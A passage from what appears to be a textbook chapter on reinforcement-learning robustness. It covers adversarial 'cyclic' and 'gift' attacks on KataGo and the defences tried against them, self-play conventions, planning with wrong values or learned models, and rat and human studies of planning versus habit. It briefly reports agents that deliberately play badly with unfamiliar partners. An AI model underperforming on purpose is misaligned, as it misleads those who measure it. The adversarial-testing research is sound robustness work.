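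A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against the protected program. The new adversary captured a large group of stones. In Go, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it. The surrounding stones form a loop, which the adversary then gradually surrounds from outside. KataGo could usually save the loop with a simple move that even someone who has played for a few months might find. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the group.

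This "cyclic" attack took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The results below are for KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, where a visit is roughly one simulated continuation in the search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

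Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. With only 50 games played at ten million visits, the attack's true win rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 58% to 83%, but the attack clearly still works. More search lowers the attack's win rate but isn't a practical fix. The researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had made its losing mistake with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

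The adversary is poor at ordinary Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on a public server it earned a rating typical of beginners. So a beginner beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Czarnecki's argument may hold among players who are all trying to play good Go, but KataGo's strength did not prevent cycles involving other kinds of players.

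People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the same server, a KataGo program run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone. Without a computer's help, Pelrine beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. Players elsewhere have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

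### Why loops cause trouble

Changing the colour of one stone can break a loop without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. Wang and colleagues found that such a change could dramatically alter KataGo's evaluation. They also found that the network's internal signals for two positions that differed in this way were similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. The network therefore seems to process loops differently from other groups.

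Wu attributes the errors partly to rules of thumb that fail on loops. A group is safe if it encloses two "eyes", which are empty points the opponent can't fill. A common rule is that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works for ordinary groups, but a loop can survive with two eyes that are false by this rule. These shapes are rare in self-play, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups. People often make the same mistake at first, but they usually learn the exception after a few examples.

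The adversary's success also depends on KataGo's fixed weights. In LoCA's terms, KataGo has a perfect model of the rules but wrong value estimates for some positions that rarely arise in its own games. It can keep losing to the same plan because it doesn't learn between games, which makes it an extreme case of stability without plasticity.

### Defences against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This was enough to stop the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat this adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. With search limited to 32 visits per move, KataGo lost none of another 50 games.

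Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks. It recovered to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different version of the cyclic attack. The extra training took about half as much compute as the original attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied this defence and two others. KataGo's developers had added more cyclic positions to its training, including some found by online players. A cyclic adversary that the researchers trained further still won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The developers then added positions from that attack, and the researchers trained another adversary, which forms an unusually large loop. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

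They also found the "gift" attack, which exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, playing as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids it. The adversary was trained with 6% as much compute as KataGo and won 91% of games against it at 512 visits, though giving KataGo more search largely stops the attack.

The second defence repeated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With enough search, each new KataGo beat the adversary it had trained against and kept beating all the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues attribute this lack of forgetting to the training window, which still held games from every round. But KataGo remained vulnerable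 to new variations on the same attack, which people found no harder to deal with than the old ones.

After the ninth round, the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using 26% as much compute as KataGo's training. A new adversary that had taken no part in the earlier rounds, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Repeated training therefore made KataGo considerably harder to attack when it searched deeply.

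The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, although Wu had added components that gather information from the whole board within a single layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might still learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with the transformer. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. A cyclic adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and the original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

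| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same | The same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, large loop | 65,536 | 56% |
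| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacks had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. It does rule out convolutional networks as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning gives the agent little reason to explore. They suggest that PSRO or similar methods might discover cyclic attacks during training and remove the weakness. A league can help only if one of its members finds the attack, since old copies of KataGo that never formed such loops on purpose would not teach it to defend against them.

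Defending against a known attack took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so it was the bottleneck. More efficient ways of finding varied attacks might therefore make adversarial training much more effective.

### KataGo in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu reports that, thanks to added examples, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. But Wu still calls the underlying problem unsolved. Loops can differ in size, the number and type of eyes, and how they interact with other groups, so nobody can add examples of every combination.

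KataGo's developers have since changed its architecture as well, releasing transformer networks in July 2026 and beginning to use them for self-play in late August. They are stronger and more efficient than the older networks. There appear to be no published results for cyclic attacks against them. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect that the weakness remains, although their transformer was a much weaker player and its training included no added examples of loops.

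A match in July 2026 shows how strong KataGo is against an opponent who plays normally. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. Shin explained that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). After months of studying KataGo, he lost the first game and won the next two, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). In the last game, he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting. Even after winning, Shin wasn't confident that he could beat KataGo consistently with two extra stones.

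Pelrine, by contrast, gave an older KataGo bot nine extra stones and still won. The two results come from different versions of KataGo, so the gap between them is inexact. But a much weaker player who knew where the program's estimates were wrong beat it, although the best human player can barely match it with a head start.

### Cooperative games and new partners

In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. Self-play has no comparable guarantee in cooperative games, because they often have several equally good equilibria, and a strategy from one may be useless with a partner who follows another.

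Suppose two agents meet in a corridor and score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Self-play might settle on either convention, and an agent trained this way always scores 1 with its own copy. If different training runs settle on left and right equally often, two agents from separate runs average only 0.5. If a task requires ten such conventions and all must match, agents from separate runs succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, while each still scores perfectly in self-play.

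An agent could adapt to a new partner by changing sides after a failure, but if both agents change sides, they fail again. If each changes with probability one half, they match half the time on each new attempt, so they need two more attempts on average. Both must also stop changing once they succeed.

Researchers study the problem in Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, and Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. They compare the scores agents earn in self-play with those they earn in cross-play, where their partners come from other training runs. A large gap indicates that the agents have learned private conventions.

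One remedy is to train an agent with a varied set of partners. Some methods create these partners by rewarding agents for doing well with copies of themselves and badly with other agents, so that the group learns different conventions. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that this can produce self-sabotage. An agent may recognise an unfamiliar partner and deliberately play badly, which lowers the cross-play score without adding a useful new way of playing.

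The proposed alternative, rational policy gradient, has every agent maximise its own reward while separate "manipulator" agents influence what it learns. In an Overcooked kitchen, two existing methods for creating variety had misleadingly low cross-play scores because of self-sabotage, while agents trained for variety with the new method still scored well with each other. The experiments also used a smaller version of Hanabi, with three or four colours and ranks instead of five. The results show progress in creating sensible training partners, but they are weaker evidence that the agents would cooperate well with people, who may use conventions that no agent in the group uses.

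### Rare failures and average scores

A possible objection to adversarial tests is that such failures hardly ever happen in ordinary play, and KataGo's history supports it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. If a fatal loop arose in one ordinary game in 100,000, it would lower KataGo's win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, too little to show up in a normal rating.

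But that frequency depends on who is playing. If one opponent in ten used the cyclic attack, the original KataGo, searching with 4,096 visits, would lose almost 10% of its games to that attack. An opponent can also learn the attack on an openly available program and use it on a private one, as the human wins against other Go programs show. A low past failure rate is therefore poor evidence about future failures once opponents can look for failures and share them.

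An average score weights each situation by how often it occurs in the test, while a worst-case test searches for situations in which the agent does badly. The win rate of the best attack found so far is a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is. A failed attack may mean that the agent is robust or that the attacker didn't search well enough. KataGo won all 50 of those games and seemed robust until the researchers trained the adversary further. A robust MDP's guarantee covers every case in a set, but someone has to specify that set in advance.

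Reports of adversarial tests need to include how much effort the attack took. Tseng and colleagues ask whether the agent makes game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much compute it takes to train an attacker, and how well extra search protects the agent. Tests that need less compute can cover more situations. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for many different situations in which an agent fails, without training an attacking agent.

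Rare failures matter less when nobody is trying to cause them. Other drivers don't study a driving agent's habits to exploit them, so a mistake it makes once in 100,000 trips may do little harm overall. But that rate holds only while the mix of situations stays the same. A closed bridge or a new goal can send the agent into states it used to avoid, and its average score on earlier trips is almost useless for predicting how well it will do there.

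## Tests of search when values or models are wrong

A model-based agent in an unfamiliar state can search instead of acting on its stored values alone. But the search also relies on learned estimates, which may be wrong in the unfamiliar states where the agent most needs to search.

### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi by self-play (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Like KataGo, it uses a neural network that outputs a probability for every legal move (the prior) and an estimate of the game's result (the value).

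Before each move, AlphaZero runs many simulations, 800 of them during training. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations, always taking the move with the highest score. In the form given by Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, the score is

Q + c · P · √N/(1 + n)

Here Q is the average value so far after the move, P is the move's prior, n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and N is the number that have passed through the position. The constant c scales the exploration bonus, which is everything after the plus sign. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. When the simulations end, AlphaZero plays the move they tried most often.

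The complete AlphaGo program, AlphaZero's predecessor, was a model-based agent, although lists of model-free successes often include it. The version that beat the European champion 5–0 chose its moves by tree search, using the exact rules of Go, supplied by its designers, to work out each next position. Its networks were trained by model-free methods. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained them on human games and self-play, without predicting next states. One of these networks, playing without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

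### A strong reply that the search neglects

Suppose the opponent has a reply that refutes AlphaZero's plan, but the network gives it a prior of only 0.001. With c = 1.5, the bonus for this untried reply after 1,600 simulations is

1.5 × 0.001 × √1,600 = 0.06

If the search initially rates the reply 0.3 below the best alternative, it won't try the reply until the bonus reaches 0.3. That takes 40,000 simulations through this one position, which may receive only a small share of all simulations. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, lets c grow slowly with N, and its settings would reduce the required number to about 22,000.

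One try is enough if the network's evaluation of the resulting position reflects the reply's strength. Otherwise the deficit remains and the bonus halves, because n is now 1. At a constant c, the kth try comes after 40,000 × k² simulations, so the second takes 160,000 and the tenth takes 4 million. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors for its own next move, but not for replies deeper in the tree, which makes it try some next moves that have low priors.

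A famous example is AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Lee lost the first three games but won the fourth after a surprising 78th move. According to Uberdude's forum post *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, AlphaGo team leader Demis Hassabis said in an interview that the program had given this move a chance of less than 1 in 10,000. With the formula and numbers above, a move with that prior would need 4 million simulations before the search first tried it.

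But neglect of Lee's move can't be the whole explanation. Once Lee had played it, AlphaGo no longer had to find it, yet WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the value network's estimate was still around 70% at move 79 and dropped sharply only at move 87. Either the search also neglected Lee's best follow-up moves, or the value network's estimates for the positions they led to were wrong.

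### Errors that averaging can't remove

In the 2017 AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues argue that errors in the value network "tend to cancel out" in tree search because the search averages over many positions. Averaging works for errors that vary independently from position to position. Suppose the network's value for every position after a certain move is 0.3 too high, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging 10,000 positions reduces the random part to about 0.002 but leaves the shared error at 0.3.

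An error in the network's evaluations does harm when it inflates the value of one move but not the others, because an error that affected every move equally wouldn't change their order. More search can then help only by reaching positions that the network evaluates correctly, or the end of the game, where the rules determine the score. Even ten million visits per move can be too few, since KataGo still lost games to the adversary of Wang and colleagues with that much search.

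AlphaGo had some protection against wrong values because it evaluated positions both with its value network and by quickly playing the game out to the end. A version that gave both methods equal weight won at least 95% of its games against versions that used other settings. Its developers suggest that the two methods complement each other.

Averaging also makes a search slow to respond to new results. Each result moves Q by 1/(n + 1) of the difference between the result and Q, so the learning rate shrinks as n grows. Suppose a move averages 0.7 over 1,000 simulations, then the search finds a refutation and every later simulation returns 0.1. Ignoring the exploration bonus, the average takes 500 more simulations to fall to 0.5, the value of an alternative move. The alternative then needs more than 1,500 visits to become the most visited move. An agent with a small search budget may therefore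 find the refutation and still play the losing move.

### Searching a changed maze

Tamassia and Böhmer tested whether search can compensate for outdated networks. They trained AlphaZero agents in an 8-by-8 maze where two walls crossed the path from start to goal, each with one gap. In one training maze, the gap was on the left in one wall and on the right in the other. They then moved the gaps without retraining the networks. The search could simulate moves in the new maze, so the agent had a correct model but an outdated prior and values.

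When both gaps switched sides, standard AlphaZero hardly improved even with a relatively large search budget. Many simulations went toward the old gap and hit the wall. Hitting the wall carries no penalty, so only discounting lowers the estimated value of the position in front of it. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, that estimate takes 14 wasted steps to halve.

The researchers' own version, Extra-Deep Planning, reached the goal by near-optimal routes in every test maze, even with a small budget. It makes three changes to the search:

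- It removes the exploration bonus, so simulations follow the most promising path further ahead.
- It keeps the relevant part of the search tree after each real step instead of starting again.
- It blocks any path that returns to a state it has already visited.

Without loop blocking, the agent's score fell almost to zero at every budget. Even with a tree of 512 positions, the agent stayed stuck behind the wall. The other two changes mattered less as the budget grew.

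Less exploration helped the agent adapt because with c = 0 the outdated prior no longer affects the search. The agent still tries every action, since this version of AlphaZero does so from each position before it starts comparing scores. This takes little compute with four actions, but not in Go, where a typical position has about 250 legal moves.

The experiment is good evidence that search can overcome wrong values without any new learning, though only in small mazes without randomness. The agent also received a correct model of the new maze, so the experiment doesn't show whether search would help when the model is out of date, as it is for a driver who hasn't heard about the closed bridge.

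### Errors that grow with depth

An agent with a learned model predicts several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the model. As *SkyJEPA* (2026) explains for small drones, every step after the first therefore starts from a state that is already slightly wrong.

Suppose the model's error in one step is at most ε, and one step of the real dynamics can multiply the distance between two states by at most L (the Lipschitz constant). If the prediction is off by e, the next one is off by at most Le + ε. After H steps, the error is at most

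ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of this form and credits it to Asadi and colleagues (2018). When L is 1, the bound is simply εH. For ε = 0.01, the largest possible errors are:

| Steps ahead | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 1.87 |

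The same model can be adequate for a system that damps disturbances and useless for one that amplifies them. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) found this with simulated and real data. The system's own dynamics affected the size and shape of the error more than anything else they varied. The bound also assumes that the one-step error stays below ε in the wrongly predicted states, even though these states may be unlike anything in the training data.

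### How far ahead to plan

Most planners look a limited number of steps ahead and then use a learned value for the state they expect to reach. Suppose that value has an error of up to δ, and that an error in the predicted state changes the value by at most the same amount. If we ignore rewards along the way, the total error is at most

γᴴ[δ + ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)]

Planning further ahead discounts the error in the stored value more heavily but adds model error. With γ = 0.9, L = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is lowest at 27 steps when ε is 0.001, at 14 steps when ε is 0.01, and at 2 steps when ε is 0.05. In the last case, planning barely improves on using the stored value directly.

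In this simple calculation, the agent should plan further ahead after a change in the goal and less far ahead after a change in the dynamics, so it would have to know which kind of change had occurred. If a goal change raises δ from 0.5 to 2 with ε at 0.01, the best depth increases from 14 steps to 22. A change in the dynamics raises ε, which reduces the best depth until the agent has corrected its model.

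*HaM-World* (2026) measured the effect of planning depth on four control tasks with a learned model. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, scores on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard depth of 6, and planning took more than three times as long. Longer plans are also harder to optimise, so prediction error may not explain the whole drop. These planners can work with short plans because they observe the real state and replan after every action.

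A smaller one-step error doesn't guarantee better plans, however. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of a world model in a simple navigation task. The version with the best one-step predictions was the worst planner for distant goals. One possible reason is that the more accurate model led the planner to favour extreme actions. But the versions also differed in how much history they used, and three versions are too few to separate the two explanations.

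Other remedies include planning at several time scales and training models to correct their own predictions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several of these methods are useful but none eliminates compounding error.

### Planners that exploit model errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it favours plans whose reward the model overestimates.

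Suppose a good plan is worth 1 and the model predicts its value correctly. All the other plans are worth 0, but their predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 of these worthless plans, the planner chooses the good one about 18% of the time. With 100, it almost never does, and typically picks a worthless plan with a predicted value of about 2.5. A more thorough search therefore makes the planner's choice worse, even though the model hasn't changed.

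An agent that keeps learning can recover from this, because carrying out an overrated plan gives it the data to correct the model.

### What MuZero's model can evaluate

MuZero plans with a learned model instead of the exact game rules that AlphaZero uses. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained the model to predict rewards, values and the actions MuZero's search would choose, without requiring it to reproduce the board or screen.

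In Go, search worked as well with MuZero's learned model as with the exact rules, even when MuZero searched for about 100 times as long per move as in training. In Atari games, extra search helped only slightly, and scores levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. The researchers suggest that the Atari model was less accurate. The policy may also have been good enough that search could add little, since MuZero played well with just one simulation per move.

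Search helped more during training than afterward. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, agents that used more simulations per move learned faster, and MuZero learned faster and scored much higher than a model-free version of the same network. Search can therefore help an agent adapt by providing better training targets, even if search adds little once training is over.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined how far the learned model can be trusted. They trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. For many sequences of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total reward the environment gave.

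Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but errors grew with the number of steps, even for MuZero's usual behaviour. Errors were larger for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search that relies on such a model may therefore reject a better policy.

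*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a modest smoothness assumption, that minimising a version of MuZero's loss also trains the model to evaluate the policy that collected the data. The result doesn't cover policies that MuZero never follows. A change in the goal may require such a policy, which could be one reason why MuZero adapted only partly when van Seijen and colleagues changed the reward.

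He and colleagues then had MuZero search without its prior, treating all actions as equally likely. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend mainly on the model.

| Task | Learned model, no prior | Learned model with prior |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Worked partly, far below the exact model | Better than the policy network alone |
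| Landing a spacecraft | Failed completely | Better than the policy network alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy network alone |

The prior kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model's predictions were more accurate. An agent with a correct model may gain from ignoring an outdated prior, as in the changed maze, but when the model is learned, the prior may keep the search from exploiting the model's errors. These tests are harsher than MuZero's normal play because they leave out its value network. With that network, search clearly outperformed the policy alone on all three tasks throughout training.

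### Planning with uncertainty

A planner can also reduce the harm from model errors by estimating where its model is unreliable. In the example with 100 worthless plans, suppose the agent knows the standard deviation of each prediction's error and subtracts three times that amount from the predicted value. It then chooses the good plan more than 99% of the time. But it will also usually reject an excellent plan whose predicted value is uncertain.

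Recent methods build estimates of uncertainty into tree search. *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025) uses a Gaussian process to influence which actions the search selects and expands. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches a variance to every prediction. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to language models that search through possible reasoning steps. A separate network scores each step several times, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and the spread of the scores measures their uncertainty. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then chooses whether to score existing steps again or generate new ones.

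This kind of estimate can miss an error that all versions of the network share, because their scores agree and the uncertainty looks low. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) gives each position in the tree its value under the worst rewards and transitions in a specified set, instead of relying on disagreement. Like a robust MDP, this method is conservative and depends on a well-chosen set.

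## Behaviour and brain studies of people and animals

To test whether a rat is planning, psychologists change what a reward is worth and see whether the behaviour that leads to it changes too, because they can't inspect the rat's value estimates. The LoCA test uses the same approach.

### Outcome devaluation

In a typical outcome devaluation experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine, where a pellet arrives. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but deliver no food. Devaluing the pellets changes the rats' goal without giving them any sign that the lever works differently.

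Withholding the food is essential because, if pressing still produced pellets, a rat acting from habit could learn from each unappealing pellet that pressing is no longer worthwhile. Without pellets, the rat will stop pressing only if it combines two facts it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now unappealing. A planner can do this, but a model-free learner stores only a value for pressing, with no record of which food pressing produces, so it keeps pressing.

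Rats' actions can be sensitive or insensitive to the devaluation of a food, according to experiments reviewed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005). After moderate training, rats press a lever much less for a devalued food. After extensive training with one lever and one food, devaluation no longer affects how much they press. But if they have learned two actions that produce two different foods, they remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Entering the food magazine, the action closest to the food, also seems to remain sensitive. The evidence for this is weaker, because in one key experiment the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers combined three groups of rats.

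Brain damage can remove either kind of control and leave the other still able to control behaviour. Rats that lose the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, makes rats insensitive to devaluation even after moderate training.

### Control by the less uncertain system

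Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain runs both systems in parallel and, for each action, uses the less uncertain value estimate. Uncertainty here means how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value, not random variation in the reward.

The planner makes better use of limited experience, but each step of its search is assumed to add some error. The system that looks up stored values adds almost none, but new information reaches the stored values of earlier actions only gradually. Both systems give old experience less weight because the task may have changed, so neither ever becomes completely certain.

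A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could explain the rats' behaviour. Suppose the planner's uncertainty is 0.5/n plus 0.01 for each step between the action and the food, and the habit system's is 2/n, where n is the number of trials that are still relevant. Old trials lose relevance, so n never exceeds 100, or 50 for each action if the rat divides its time between two.

| Situation | Trials that count | Planner's uncertainty | Habit system's uncertainty | System in control |
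|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, moderate training | 25 | 0.040 | 0.080 | Planner |
| Lever, extensive training | 100 | 0.025 | 0.020 | Habit |
| Lever, extensive training, two actions and foods | 50 | 0.030 | 0.040 | Planner |
| Magazine, extensive training | 100 | 0.015 | 0.020 | Planner |

The simulations by Daw, Niv and Dayan, which used approximate Bayesian learning, produced the same pattern. The researchers wanted to explain which system controls behaviour in each situation and did not try to fit exact response rates. Their explanation also depends on the assumed search error. Without it, the planner's estimates in the example would always be more certain, and habits would never take over.

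### The two-step task

Devaluation experiments usually change the goal only once. The two-step task changes the rewards continually, so researchers can look for planning on every trial. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task, which 17 people each completed for about 200 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two options. Each option led to its usual second stage 70% of the time and to the other option's second stage 30% of the time. They then made another choice, which won money with a probability that drifted slowly throughout the experiment.

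Suppose the left option leads to a pink stage 70% of the time and to a blue stage otherwise, while the right option does the reverse. A person chooses left, reaches the blue stage, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again because left led to a win, whereas a planner becomes more likely to choose right because right is the more reliable way to reach blue. If the win raises the value of the blue stage by 0.1, the planner's value for right rises by 0.07 and its value for left by 0.03. After a common transition, both strategies favour repeating a choice that won, so choices after rare transitions distinguish them.

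Both model-free and model-based values influenced the participants' choices, with median weights of 61% and 39% respectively in the best-fitting model. Participants differed considerably, and the indicator of planning was positive in only 10 of the 17.

Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to reward prediction errors, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions. This was unexpected because researchers had associated the region with model-free learning. The model-based signal was stronger in people whose choices relied more on planning. These results are evidence against two fully separate systems, which Daw, Niv and Dayan had assumed for simplicity.

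### When habit looks like planning

A model-free learner can sometimes produce the planner's pattern of choices. Suppose one option in the pink stage is the best for a long time. The learner comes to prefer left, which usually leads to pink, and tends to repeat it. When it chooses left, most of its wins follow common transitions and most of its losses follow rare ones. When it chooses right, its wins more often follow rare transitions, and it soon switches back. It therefore repeats its choice more often after common wins and rare losses, as a planner would.

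Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, chose sequences of reward probabilities in advance so that no option stayed best for too long. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that seemingly harmless changes to the task can make model-free strategies look model-based. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* adds that changing the structure of the task changes the pattern each strategy should produce. Researchers therefore can't apply the original analysis to every new version.

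To compare individuals, researchers also need the measure to be reliable for each person. In *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) tried to improve individual estimates by analysing reaction times as well as choices.

A low planning score may also mean that planning wasn't worth the effort. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little incentive to plan. The incentive was also small in a version for monkeys, described in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* (Miranda, Butler and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's simulations, a planner earned 1.30 units of reward per trial, less than 5% more than the 1.24 earned by a model-free learner. Random choice earned 1.00.

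People seem to learn when planning is worthwhile. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) had 140 students choose between spaceships that flew to one of two planets, where the amount of treasure changed over time. There were two pairs of ships, each with one ship for each planet. A planner who found treasure with one pair would know which ship to take from the other pair, but a model-free learner would have to learn about each pair separately.

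For the first 125 trials, the pair changed from one trial to the next 80% of the time for one group, which made planning useful, and 20% of the time for the other. Both groups then took the same test, in which the pair changed half the time. The group that had seen more changes planned more, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and this difference must have come from what they had learned earlier.

### Arbitration in the human prefrontal cortex

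The uncertainty theory predicts that people will plan less when their model makes poor predictions. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 24 adults, 22 of whom did the task in a brain scanner. Each trial had two stages and could end with a silver, red or blue token. The screen showed each colour's value at the start of the trial, so the best goal could change from one trial to the next.

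The researchers varied how often a choice led to its usual next state (90% or 50% of the time) and how many options people had at the second stage (two or four). They compared 117 versions of a model that mixed planning with model-free learning. In these models, unexpected states lowered the estimated reliability of planning, and unexpected rewards lowered that of model-free learning.

In the best-fitting version of the model, people planned less when transitions were unpredictable, as the theory predicts. Simulations suggested that planning would have led to better choices in every condition, so people weren't simply using the strategy that worked best. They planned more when they had more options, although the researchers had expected the extra computation to push them towards habit. When the task was both unpredictable and complex, people shifted back towards model-free control.

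Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the side of the front of the brain, tracked the reliability of both systems. It most closely followed whichever system was more reliable at the time, and this signal was weaker when people had more options. The same group had also found reliability signals there in an earlier study.

The best-fitting model also had an unusual model-free component, which kept separate values for trials on which silver, red or blue was worth the most. Such a learner can respond immediately to a familiar goal without planning, as long as something indicates which goal applies. A quick response to a displayed goal therefore does not prove that someone is planning.

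### Changing rewards or transitions

Successor representations are another way to respond quickly to a new goal. They are successor features in which each feature records visits to one state. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that ordinary temporal-difference learning can produce some behaviour that looks model-based if it uses this representation.

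Researchers distinguish successor representations from full planning by changing the rewards in one condition and the transitions in another. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version of this test for people. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. If A, B, C leads to 10 points and X, Y, Z leads to 1 point, people should prefer to start at A.

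In the next phase, every sequence starts from the second picture. In the reward condition, C now leads to 1 point and Z to 10. In the transition condition, the rewards stay the same, but B now leads to Z and Y to C. Finally, participants choose between A and X, which they haven't seen since the change. In both conditions, X is now the better choice.

| Learner | Choice after the rewards change | Choice after the transitions change |
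|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A | A |
| Successor representation | X | A |
| Planner | X | X |

A learner that uses a successor representation can adjust to a change in rewards by updating only the value of state C. If the transitions change instead, the representation still predicts that state A leads to C until the learner passes through A again.

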